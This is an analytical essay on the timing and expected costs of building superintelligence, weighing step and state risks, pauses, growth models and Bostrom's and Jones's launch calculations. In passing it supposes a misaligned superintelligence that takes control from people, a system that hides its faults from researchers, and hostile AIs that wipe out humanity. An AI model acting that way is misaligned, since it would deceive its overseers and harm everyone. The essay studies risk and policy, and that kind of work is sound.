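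This objection is serious but not decisive. The historical order of technologies arose when hardly anyone was trying to change it. Some protections also work against many threats, so developers needn't know what the next weapon will be. Clean air, for example, stops both natural and engineered viruses. The same AI model can also help both attackers and defenders, which lets its developer choose who gets it first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Such a head start lasts only until a less careful developer releases a similar model, and it does little to protect systems whose owners can't repair them in time.

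Yudkowsky also applied the idea to AI itself, comparing it with advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual molecules. He thought that an AI with benevolent aims would make nanotechnology much easier to manage. Nanotechnology could provide enormous computing power, which would make it easier to build AI but no easier to give it good aims. So, other things being equal, he preferred to face the problem of AI first. Similar reasoning could support developing AI before more dangerous biotechnology. But it works only if people make the AI safe, and hurrying to build AI ahead of other technologies would leave them less time to do so. Yudkowsky now wants a halt to the development of advanced AI instead.

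## Whether AI lowers total risk over the long run

Humanity might face the danger of building a superintelligence only once, whereas asteroids and nuclear weapons threaten it every year. Running one large risk can make sense if it removes many smaller ones, so whether AI lowers total risk may depend on how far ahead we look. To keep the comparison simple, we count only survival, meaning that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and ignore how rich or happy people are.

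### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as some condition lasts. For example, while people have no way to deflect large asteroids, the risk of an impact is about twice as high over two centuries as over a single century. A step risk comes from making a transition, and humanity faces it once.

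Nuclear weapons brought both a one-time risk and a lasting one. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and the worry ended with the test. The danger of nuclear war has continued for as long as the weapons have existed.

Creating the first superintelligence looks mostly like a step risk. If the system is misaligned, people may lose control of it soon afterwards. If it is aligned, it might reduce the dangers people already face, or help them settle other planets so that a disaster on Earth wouldn't kill everyone. In that case, humanity would face one step risk and then lower state risks in every later century.

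### One large risk against many small ones

Let s be the chance of catastrophe in each century without AI. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − s, two centuries with probability (1 − s)^2, and so on. With AI, it first has to survive the step, which goes wrong with probability p, and then faces a risk of t in each century. The chances of surviving N centuries are:

- Without AI: (1 − s)^N
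- With AI: (1 − p) × (1 − t)^N

Suppose s is 5 per cent, p is 20 per cent and t is 0.5 per cent. The last column below shows what happens if AI leaves the risk per century at 5 per cent.

| Centuries | Survival without AI | With AI, t = 0.5% | With AI, t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 79.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 78.0% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 76.1% | 47.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 48.5% | 0.5% |

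If AI cuts the later risk to 0.5 per cent, humanity's chance of survival is much lower with AI than without it over the first century, equal after about 480 years and far higher after ten thousand. If t equals s, the chance with AI is always four-fifths of what it would be without AI, because humanity has run the step risk and AI has not reduced the later risk.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured s, p or t. But the time AI would take to make up for the step depends heavily on how far it lowers the risk per century. If AI cut that risk only from 5 to 4 per cent, making up for the step would take about 2,100 years. If it removed only natural risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 10,000 per century, it would take more than 200,000 years.

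The later risk also includes any dangers that AI itself keeps creating. People could go on misusing it, and each more powerful generation of systems might bring a new risk of catastrophe. Even if the first superintelligence is safe, ten later generations with a 2 per cent risk each would together carry a risk of about 18 per cent.

### When delay would lower total risk

People could also delay building a superintelligence until they know more about making it safe. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), delay lowers total risk if an extra year of alignment research reduces the step risk (the one-time risk from creating a superintelligence) by more than that year adds in other risks.

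McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guesses that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point, so solving alignment would take about fifty years. He takes the state risks from Ord's estimates for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which add up to about 0.003 per cent a year. On these figures, a year of delay lowers the risk from superintelligence by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk.

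McAleese says that if state risks were the only other danger, people could wait a thousand years without adding much risk. His figures imply that the wait would add about 3 per cent, and that the last 950 years would bring no further benefit, because researchers would have solved alignment within the first 50.

His rule slightly overstates the danger added by waiting. An asteroid that strikes during the extra year deprives humanity of its future only if the superintelligence wouldn't have destroyed that future anyway. With a 50 per cent step risk, the danger added by waiting is therefore only about half the year's state risk.

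Other new technologies make it harder to decide whether to hurry AI, because they also bring step risks. McAleese uses Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers to get a total risk of about 8 per cent this century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. He concludes that hurrying might reduce total risk if the other step risks are larger than AI's, or growing. But his own rule compares yearly changes in risk, not totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8 per cent is less than 0.1 per cent a year, which is less than a tenth of the reduction in AI risk he thinks a year of alignment research achieves.

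The case for building AI quickly is stronger if a particular danger is coming soon and AI could arrive first. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, but an aligned superintelligence would prevent every later catastrophe. Building it now gives an 80 per cent chance of survival. If people wait and face an 8 per cent risk from biotechnology first, their chance of survival is higher only if the risk from AI has fallen below about 13 per cent by the time they build it.

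The first of readers' two main criticisms of the report was that McAleese hadn't justified his assumption of steady progress, since reducing the risk from 50 to 49 per cent is probably much easier than reducing it from 2 to 1. He replied that a growing number of researchers, working on systems more like the final one, might make up for the diminishing returns, though he accepted that he might have underestimated how much returns would diminish.

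His conclusion doesn't depend on the step risk falling in a straight line, however. Suppose it starts at 50 per cent and halves every ten years. The first year of delay removes more than three percentage points, but a year of delay fifty years later removes only about a tenth of a point. With the other step risks spread evenly, waiting would stop reducing total risk after about fifty years, which still supports a long delay, though not one of several centuries.

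The other criticism was that an aligned superintelligence might not remove every other danger. McAleese answered that it would by definition, since it would be safe itself and powerful enough to deal with the rest. But people might not build anything that fits that definition. The first aligned system might be cleverer than any person and still unable to stop a war between two states that have similar systems. One reader pointed out that governments might attack a superintelligence that threatened their interests, and McAleese agreed that its arrival could make conflict more likely.

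Delay could even increase the step risk. McAleese notes that if chips keep getting cheaper while the leading companies wait, more groups will be able to build a superintelligence, and some may be careless. He thinks his guesses need only be right to within a factor of ten. That is enough when the gap is 300-fold, but if a year of research reduced the risk by 0.1 points instead of one, the other step risks would nearly cancel the benefit of waiting.

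*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the distinction to AI development. Running a model of a given ability creates a state risk, because every extra month gives it another chance to do harm. Moving to a more capable model creates a step risk. Slowing down adds months of state risk without changing the step risk, so it helps only if researchers use the time to make the models safer.

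Gan takes his main scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause at the start would cut this risk to 40 per cent, and calculates that this would require each month of safety research to remove about 8 per cent of all later danger. Under his equation, research half as productive would cut the risk from 75 per cent to about 57 per cent. If the research achieved nothing, the risk would rise slightly, to about 76 per cent.

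In a stricter plan, a company would use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then develop AI at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Gan calculates that this would leave an 8 per cent risk even if safety research were only 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. But nobody knows how productive safety research is, and these figures follow from the scenario's assumptions. One is that the danger ends once AI can outdo the top experts, which is much like McAleese's assumption about aligned superintelligence.

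### The time of perils

Even a risk of 0.5 per cent a century makes catastrophe almost certain in the end. For humanity to have a very long future, the risk has to become extremely small. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous, risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this hypothesis lacks good support. His main target is the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the risk is so high. He starts from a simple model, developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century that humanity survives is worth v and every century carries the same risk r:

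1. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on.
2. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 and so on without end.
3. Each term is 1 − r times the one before, so the sum is the first term divided by 1 − (1 − r), or r.
4. The expected value is v(1 − r)/r.

Cutting the risk from 20 per cent a century to 2 per cent a century raises the value of the future from four centuries to 49.

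Now suppose people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. They are certain to get this century's value, v, and can then expect a future worth v(1 − r)/r. The total is v/r, which is v more than before. So removing all of this century's risk adds the value of one century, whatever r is. In a summary of the paper, Riley Harris gives the example that halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent.

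The time of perils hypothesis greatly changes the result. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, the expected future is worth 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 200. This large gain depends on the dangerous period being short. If it lasted ten centuries at 20 per cent each, humanity would have only about an 11 per cent chance of reaching the safe period.

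Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall. The first is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, but he finds no precise version of this argument that works. The second is that people will settle other planets, which probably wouldn't protect them from bioterrorism or misaligned AI. The third, which he considers the best, is that richer societies will spend more on safety.

Thorstad mentions advanced AI only in a footnote. One reader of Harris's summary objected that AI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. Another replied that nobody has shown that an aligned AI would fix everything forever. So Thorstad's three rebuttals do not answer the most important argument for the hypothesis, but its supporters still have to make the case for that argument.

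That case has some strengths. Human safeguards decay because officials retire, governments fall and people forget why a rule existed. An AI system needn't age, and engineers could make exact copies of it and check them for errors, so it might monitor for dangerous viruses or weapons for thousands of years. Neither growing wisdom nor settlements on Mars would provide such lasting monitoring.

The safeguard would have to work against every danger, including later inventions and rival AI systems. If several states had their own superintelligences, nuclear deterrence might continue, with superintelligences advising each side. A single authority could enforce safety everywhere, but it might become a permanent tyranny. AI is a better reason to expect a lasting fall in risk than the first two Thorstad considers, but only if people align it and solve the political problem of who controls it.

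Even a small chance of a lasting fall in risk can greatly increase how long humanity survives on average. In one example, the step risk is still 20 per cent, and aligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the later risk to 0.1 per cent a century. Otherwise the later risk stays at 5 per cent. Humanity then survives about 94 centuries on average, compared with 19 if it never builds AI and the risk stays at 5 per cent. Nearly all the difference comes from the unlikely case in which AI cuts the later risk.

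But a world without AI might become safe too, through treaties, better defences or wiser government. If it also had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, it could expect 117 centuries, and AI would again make things worse by a fifth. Let q₁ be the chance of lasting safety if the AI step goes well, and q₀ the chance without AI. When lasting safety is the only way to a very long future, AI makes that future more likely only if:

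(1 − p) × q₁ > q₀

With a 20 per cent step risk, AI has to make lasting safety more than 1.25 times as likely as it would be without AI. If the chance without AI is 10 per cent, AI has to raise it above 12.5 per cent, which seems easy for an aligned superintelligence. If the chance without AI is above 80 per cent, AI can't help. Anyone who thinks AI lowers total risk must therefore have some doubt that people would reach lasting safety without it. Building AI later, at a lower step risk, may also be better than building it now.

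### Growth as a route to safety

Thorstad's third argument is an economic one from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested in 2020 that people are now advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops the idea with a new model.

In a model without any safety policy, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, and humanity passes through each level once. The total risk at a level is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there. If a dangerous level carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, a society that takes 100 years to pass through it has about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while one that takes 50 years has about a 4.9 per cent chance.

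Faster growth can raise the risk in the near future and still lower the total, because dangerous technology arrives sooner but people spend fewer years exposed to it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the same explanation. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe eventually happens however fast growth is, so speeding up doesn't change the chance of it. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level also eventually leads to catastrophe, because the risk continues every year.

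This simple version gives no reason to think that later technology will be safer. The second version adds a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then:

- Consumption = A × x
- Yearly risk = a constant × A^α × x^β

If x is fixed, better technology raises the risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means a society can always lower the risk by holding its consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

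In the model, a poor society gains so much from extra consumption that its best policy is to spend nothing on safety, and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have a more valuable future to lose, so they start spending on safety and eventually the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality.

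Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly people value extra consumption less as they consume more, which is represented by γ in the model. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At 1 or below, people keep valuing extra consumption so much that the risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

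In their main example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, growth at 2 per cent a year and today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. With these values, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small benefit depends on the government spending the right amount on safety.

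Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model for assuming that consumption causes the risk, when the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model resolves his criticisms. On this point it mostly does, because risk now rises with the level of technology. It doesn't fully resolve his other two objections, that more spending may not be enough to control the risk and that real governments may not choose the best policy.

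There are good reasons to doubt that governments will spend enough on safety. The Australian Treasury's 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* points out that future people can't vote or buy insurance, and that each country can benefit from other countries' safety spending without paying for it. A commenter in an online discussion of the earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that fear of conquest can make countries develop dangerous technology however rich they are.

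AI raises a more basic problem for the argument for speed. The argument assumes that all the important risks are state risks, which depend on how long people spend at each level of technology. If the danger comes from building the first superintelligence, getting there sooner doesn't reduce it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise this and also model risks that come from the process of development. Without a safety policy, faster development can have three effects:

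- If doubling the speed less than doubles the yearly risk, the total risk falls.
- If it exactly doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, as in Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't make each pull more dangerous.
- If it more than doubles the yearly risk, the total rises.

AI may well belong in the last group, because researchers who hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next. If doubling the speed of development quadrupled the yearly risk, passing through the same range of technology would take half as long but carry twice the total risk.

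Good policy can change this. In the model, faster development leads the government to spend more on safety. With the main example's numbers, speed could lower total risk even in the quadrupling case, once safety spending had begun. But this result relies on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses does this because it covers every laboratory in the area, while safety equipment protects only the laboratory that has it. Alignment research could be either, depending on whether a method that works on one AI system also works on the next.

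The model's main result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader raised the argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, so slower growth would give people more time to work on safety. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own mathematical examples, safety improves with time and can't be sped up. Speeding up the dangerous technology then makes catastrophe certain, where survival had been possible.

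AI itself might also take over decisions about safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) expect that advanced AI could take the extinction risk from growth into account. But they warn that if people fix its values before anyone recognises this risk, it may underestimate the danger and spend too little on safety, even though a wealthier world would have the means to protect itself.

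In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is usually lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero, and that this rate may be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that if the danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, going faster makes the transition riskier, so the safest speed may be somewhere in the middle.

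That conclusion is about technology as a whole. People could keep improving vaccines, clean energy and ordinary software while holding back superintelligence, and they would probably grow richer and more willing to pay for safety in the meantime. The growth model therefore gives a good reason not to stop all technological progress, but it supports faster AI development only if alignment research keeps up, or if AI would reduce other risks by more than the faster development adds.

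## How much risk the benefits could justify

If survival is all that counts, nothing AI could give the survivors would justify a greater risk of extinction. But people regularly accept a small risk of death for a better life, for example when they take a dangerous job for higher pay. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones each apply that reasoning to humanity as a whole. They model a future in which AI either makes life much better or kills everyone, and work out when the gamble is worth taking. Jones mainly weighs the risk of extinction against greater wealth, and Bostrom weighs it against longer life.

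### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using the AI also carries a chance δ of human extinction. If society uses it for T years and then stops:

- Consumption per person = today's consumption × e^(0.1 × T)
- Chance of survival = e^(−δ × T)

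The best T depends on the curvature of utility (γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model). The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

Jones's reasoning goes like this when the risk is 1 per cent a year:

1. A typical estimate values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.
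2. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent. It also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is a cost of 6 per cent. The gain is larger, so society should use the AI.
3. As people grow richer, they value a year of life at more years of consumption, because they would miss the consumption less.
4. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the cost of another year of AI then equals the gain.

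How soon society reaches that point depends on the curvature.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead, the loss from the first year of AI (12 per cent) exceeds the gain (10 per cent), so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever of these curvatures is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. With γ at 1, the acceptable risk falls from one in three to zero when the yearly risk goes from 1 to 2 per cent. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk that precisely, so we can't use the model to decide how much risk to accept.

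Its lesson about curvature is more useful, because it holds even if AI makes everyone infinitely rich. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be. With γ at 2, a year at today's average American consumption has a value of 6 in Jones's formula, and a year of infinite consumption has a value of 7. A single gamble between infinite wealth and extinction is then worth taking only if the chance of success times 7 is more than 6, so the risk of extinction has to be below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. With γ at 3, it has to be below about 8 per cent. With γ at 1, there is no ceiling, and enough wealth could justify almost any risk.

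Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to build advanced AI if the extinction risk can't be eliminated. They find that this changes only if welfare has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot to make AI safer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites a later estimate by Jones that it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

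The estimate that a year of life is worth six years' consumption comes from a rich country, and Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk for higher living standards. With γ at 2, his formula implies that someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. At a 2 per cent annual risk of extinction, that person would want to use the AI for about five years, a total risk of about 10 per cent, while the average American would not use it at all. But they can't each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill them both.

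Jones's simple model also leaves out growth without AI and the chance that a pause would make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include both. In August 2025, a correction to the code showed that a pause is the best choice in some of the cases modelled.

### Why longer life changes the answer

Jones is cautious about extinction, but he finds that a much larger risk can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. This holds even for a society that cares a lot about the future, because extra years of life add value despite the ceiling on how good each year can be.

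If γ is again 2, 40 more years of life at today's consumption are worth 40 × 6, or 240. For someone with 40 years left, infinite wealth would raise the total to 280, but another 40 years at today's consumption would raise it to 480. This person should accept a risk of death of up to one in seven to become infinitely rich, and up to one in two to double the years left. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

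### The simplest case for launching

Bostrom (2026) bases his whole argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on longer life. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. The patient may die during surgery, but will die anyway without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

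He first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one:

1. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
2. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If a superintelligence kept everyone that healthy, people would live for about 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.
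3. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If success raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400-year life counts as about 33 years and the 40-year life as about 18. The limit then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, which is still a very high chance of killing everyone.

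### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's main model, waiting lowers the chance that the launch goes wrong, but some people who might otherwise have lived for centuries die before it happens.

Suppose a launch today has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts that risk by a tenth of its current level. The first year lowers the risk by about five percentage points. A person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but half of those deaths would have happened in a failed launch anyway, so they offset only about 1.25 points of the gain, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19 per cent. Another year would lower it by only about two points, and deaths during the wait would offset about two, so that is the time to launch.

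The table gives the best wait in several versions of the model. In all of them, the risk falls by a tenth each year. In the last two columns, the discount rate is still 3 per cent, and life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now.

| Risk if launched now | Basic model | With discounting | With better life too | With risk aversion too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
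| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. Expecting a better life after the launch favours launching sooner, while risk aversion favours more caution.

Bostrom assumes mild risk aversion, though, based on studies of how people value years of life. A life 35 times as long counts for about 14 times as much. People who wanted an ordinary lifespan much more than the centuries after it would wait longer to launch. Even with all three changes, the best time to launch in the 50 per cent case is when the risk is still about 21 per cent.

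The speed of safety research matters as much as the starting risk. If a launch today has a 50 per cent risk and research halves the risk every year, the best wait in the basic model is 3.9 years. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. But with a discount rate of 3 per cent, the best wait in that slow case is 29 years, so a moderate change in how much people care about the future can delay the best launch date by decades.

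### Reaching capability fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have a superintelligence to study, followed by slower progress as they run out of easy problems. Until then, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. After that, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use its help.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the technology is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If society could also speed up development, it would do best to reach the technology immediately and then pause for 1.3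 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The 1.3 years equals the length of the fast period that Bostrom assumed (0.3 years plus one). The model therefore shows that people should pause while safety research is going unusually well, but it gives no evidence that this fast period will happen, or of how long it would last. If the real system were hard to study, or hid its faults, there would be much less reason to hurry to build it.

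Bostrom also tried adding safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. People then do better if they launch sooner when the system keeps passing and wait longer when it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. But this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

A late pause would also be hard to carry out. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. He estimates the current lead at a few months, so a 1.3-year pause would need an agreement between rivals or government action. A race to reach the technology first could make such an agreement harder to get.

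Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might push the work into secret military projects, or it might never end. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that several of these describe a failed pause, not drawbacks of a successful one. That is fair, but anyone who proposes a pause still has to consider how likely it is to fail. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

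### Objections to the surgery comparison

Several readers took 97 per cent as a level of risk Bostrom would accept. One of them noticed a footnote saying the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would kill. The simple model would then justify killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, which nearly everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that he built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He added that deliberately killing people at random may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same.

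His reply answers the charge that he recommends a 97 per cent risk. But the reader's objection also applies to the later models, because they still add up years of life for people now alive, and in some of them launching is the better choice at a risk of one in five.

Another reader complained that Bostrom hardly considers whether people could get longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom does model a large fall in death rates before the launch. If the technology is available now and carries a 50 per cent risk, this fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. But he never estimates how likely such a fall is. He told readers that better medicine for ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, though progress has been slow so far, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. If he is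 right, current AI could weaken the case for taking a large risk with more advanced AI.

The averages also hold only if everyone gets the new treatments. If only one person in a hundred lived for 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years. A launch would then raise the average at any risk below about 25 per cent, even though 99 people in a hundred would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

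Both Jones and Bostrom also treat extinction as the worst outcome. One reader pointed out that a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence might keep people alive in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest risk that Bostrom's simplest calculation could justify would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

The comparison with surgery is weakest when we consider what remains after a death. When one person dies in an operation, their children, friends and unfinished work remain. If everyone dies, nobody is left to remember them or carry on anything they cared about. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents. That seems reasonable for relatives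 who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, since only a few people want humanity to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes but left them for a separate analysis.

### Who decides

A patient also chooses whether to have the operation. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, centres his criticism on consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1 per cent.

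When a reader raised a similar worry, Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and that a study of AI's consequences can likewise inform whoever decides. That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who has the right to act on it.

Consent would be hard to get because people's interests differ. In the basic model, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live would do best to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left would do best to wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain most from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. A majority could therefore vote to impose a deadly risk on the young, or to take away the last hope of the old. These harms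 aren't quite equal, because the old would die of causes that nobody imposed on them, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might have lived for decades.

### People now alive and people yet to be born

The deepest disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist in the future, so the loss from extinction includes all their lives.

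Bostrom is better known for the impersonal view. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* assumes ten million billion future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives. Häggström therefore finds it striking that Bostrom now leaves future people out. He accepts that Bostrom says so openly, but calls the passage where he does "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell critics that he was only working out the implications of the person-affecting view, not recommending anything.

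One reader objected that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If only people now alive count, and only superintelligence can save them, a huge gamble looks worthwhile. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is right all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complex morality, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments behave more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. I think most readers would agree that both are right about the behaviour they describe, but only the critic's point bears on extinction.

 

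Comparing a launch now with one in 50 years shows how much this matters. Suppose again that a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk and that research lowers the risk by a tenth each year. Suppose also that humanity could otherwise last for a billion years, with a billion people alive at a time.

| | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the launch kills everyone | 20% | 0.1% |
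| Average years left for each person now alive | 1,120 | 429 |
| Expected share of humanity's future that survives | 80% | 99.9% |

An immediate launch would give the eight billion people now alive about 690 more years each on average, or about 5.5 trillion years of life in total. But future people would lose 200,000 trillion years of life, about 36,000 times as much. The launch would still be worse overall if a year of a future person's life counted only one ten-thousandth as much as a year for someone alive today.

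If future years count equally, waiting becomes the better choice as long as humanity could otherwise keep its present population for more than about 3,500 years. On the impersonal view, the main way to defend an early launch is to argue that waiting is dangerous too. For that argument to work in this example, other disasters would have to add nearly 20 percentage points of extinction risk over the 50 years. McAleese puts the total risk from other human-made dangers at about 8 per cent a century, which would add only about four points.

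*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same argument about settling space. Through extinction, humanity would lose every galaxy it could have reached, while some enthusiasts say it loses one with each year of delay. The overview therefore recommends developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible (for example, less than 0.001 per cent a century). That standard would be far too strict if other dangers were larger and only AI could remove them.

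Most people probably hold a view somewhere between the two, and a reader of Bostrom's paper tested one. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive is eight months, after which they can expect about 1,120 years of life each. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

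## Futures that are good in some ways and bad in others

Most of Jones's and Bostrom's calculations have two endings: people live far better, or everyone dies. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023), in *Five Worlds of AI*, describe a wider range of futures:

- AI-Fizzle: progress stalls, perhaps because better systems cost too much to run. AI turns out like nuclear power, useful but disappointing.
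- Futurama: AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, but it remains a tool. People use it for good and ill, and on the whole it reduces poverty and improves health.
- AI-Dystopia: the technology is much the same as in Futurama, but governments and companies use it to watch everyone, and a tiny elite gets rich while masses of people lose their jobs.
- Singularia: AIs improve themselves until they resemble an alien civilisation, and they treat people kindly.
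- Paperclipalypse: AIs become just as powerful, but they are hostile or indifferent to people, who die out.

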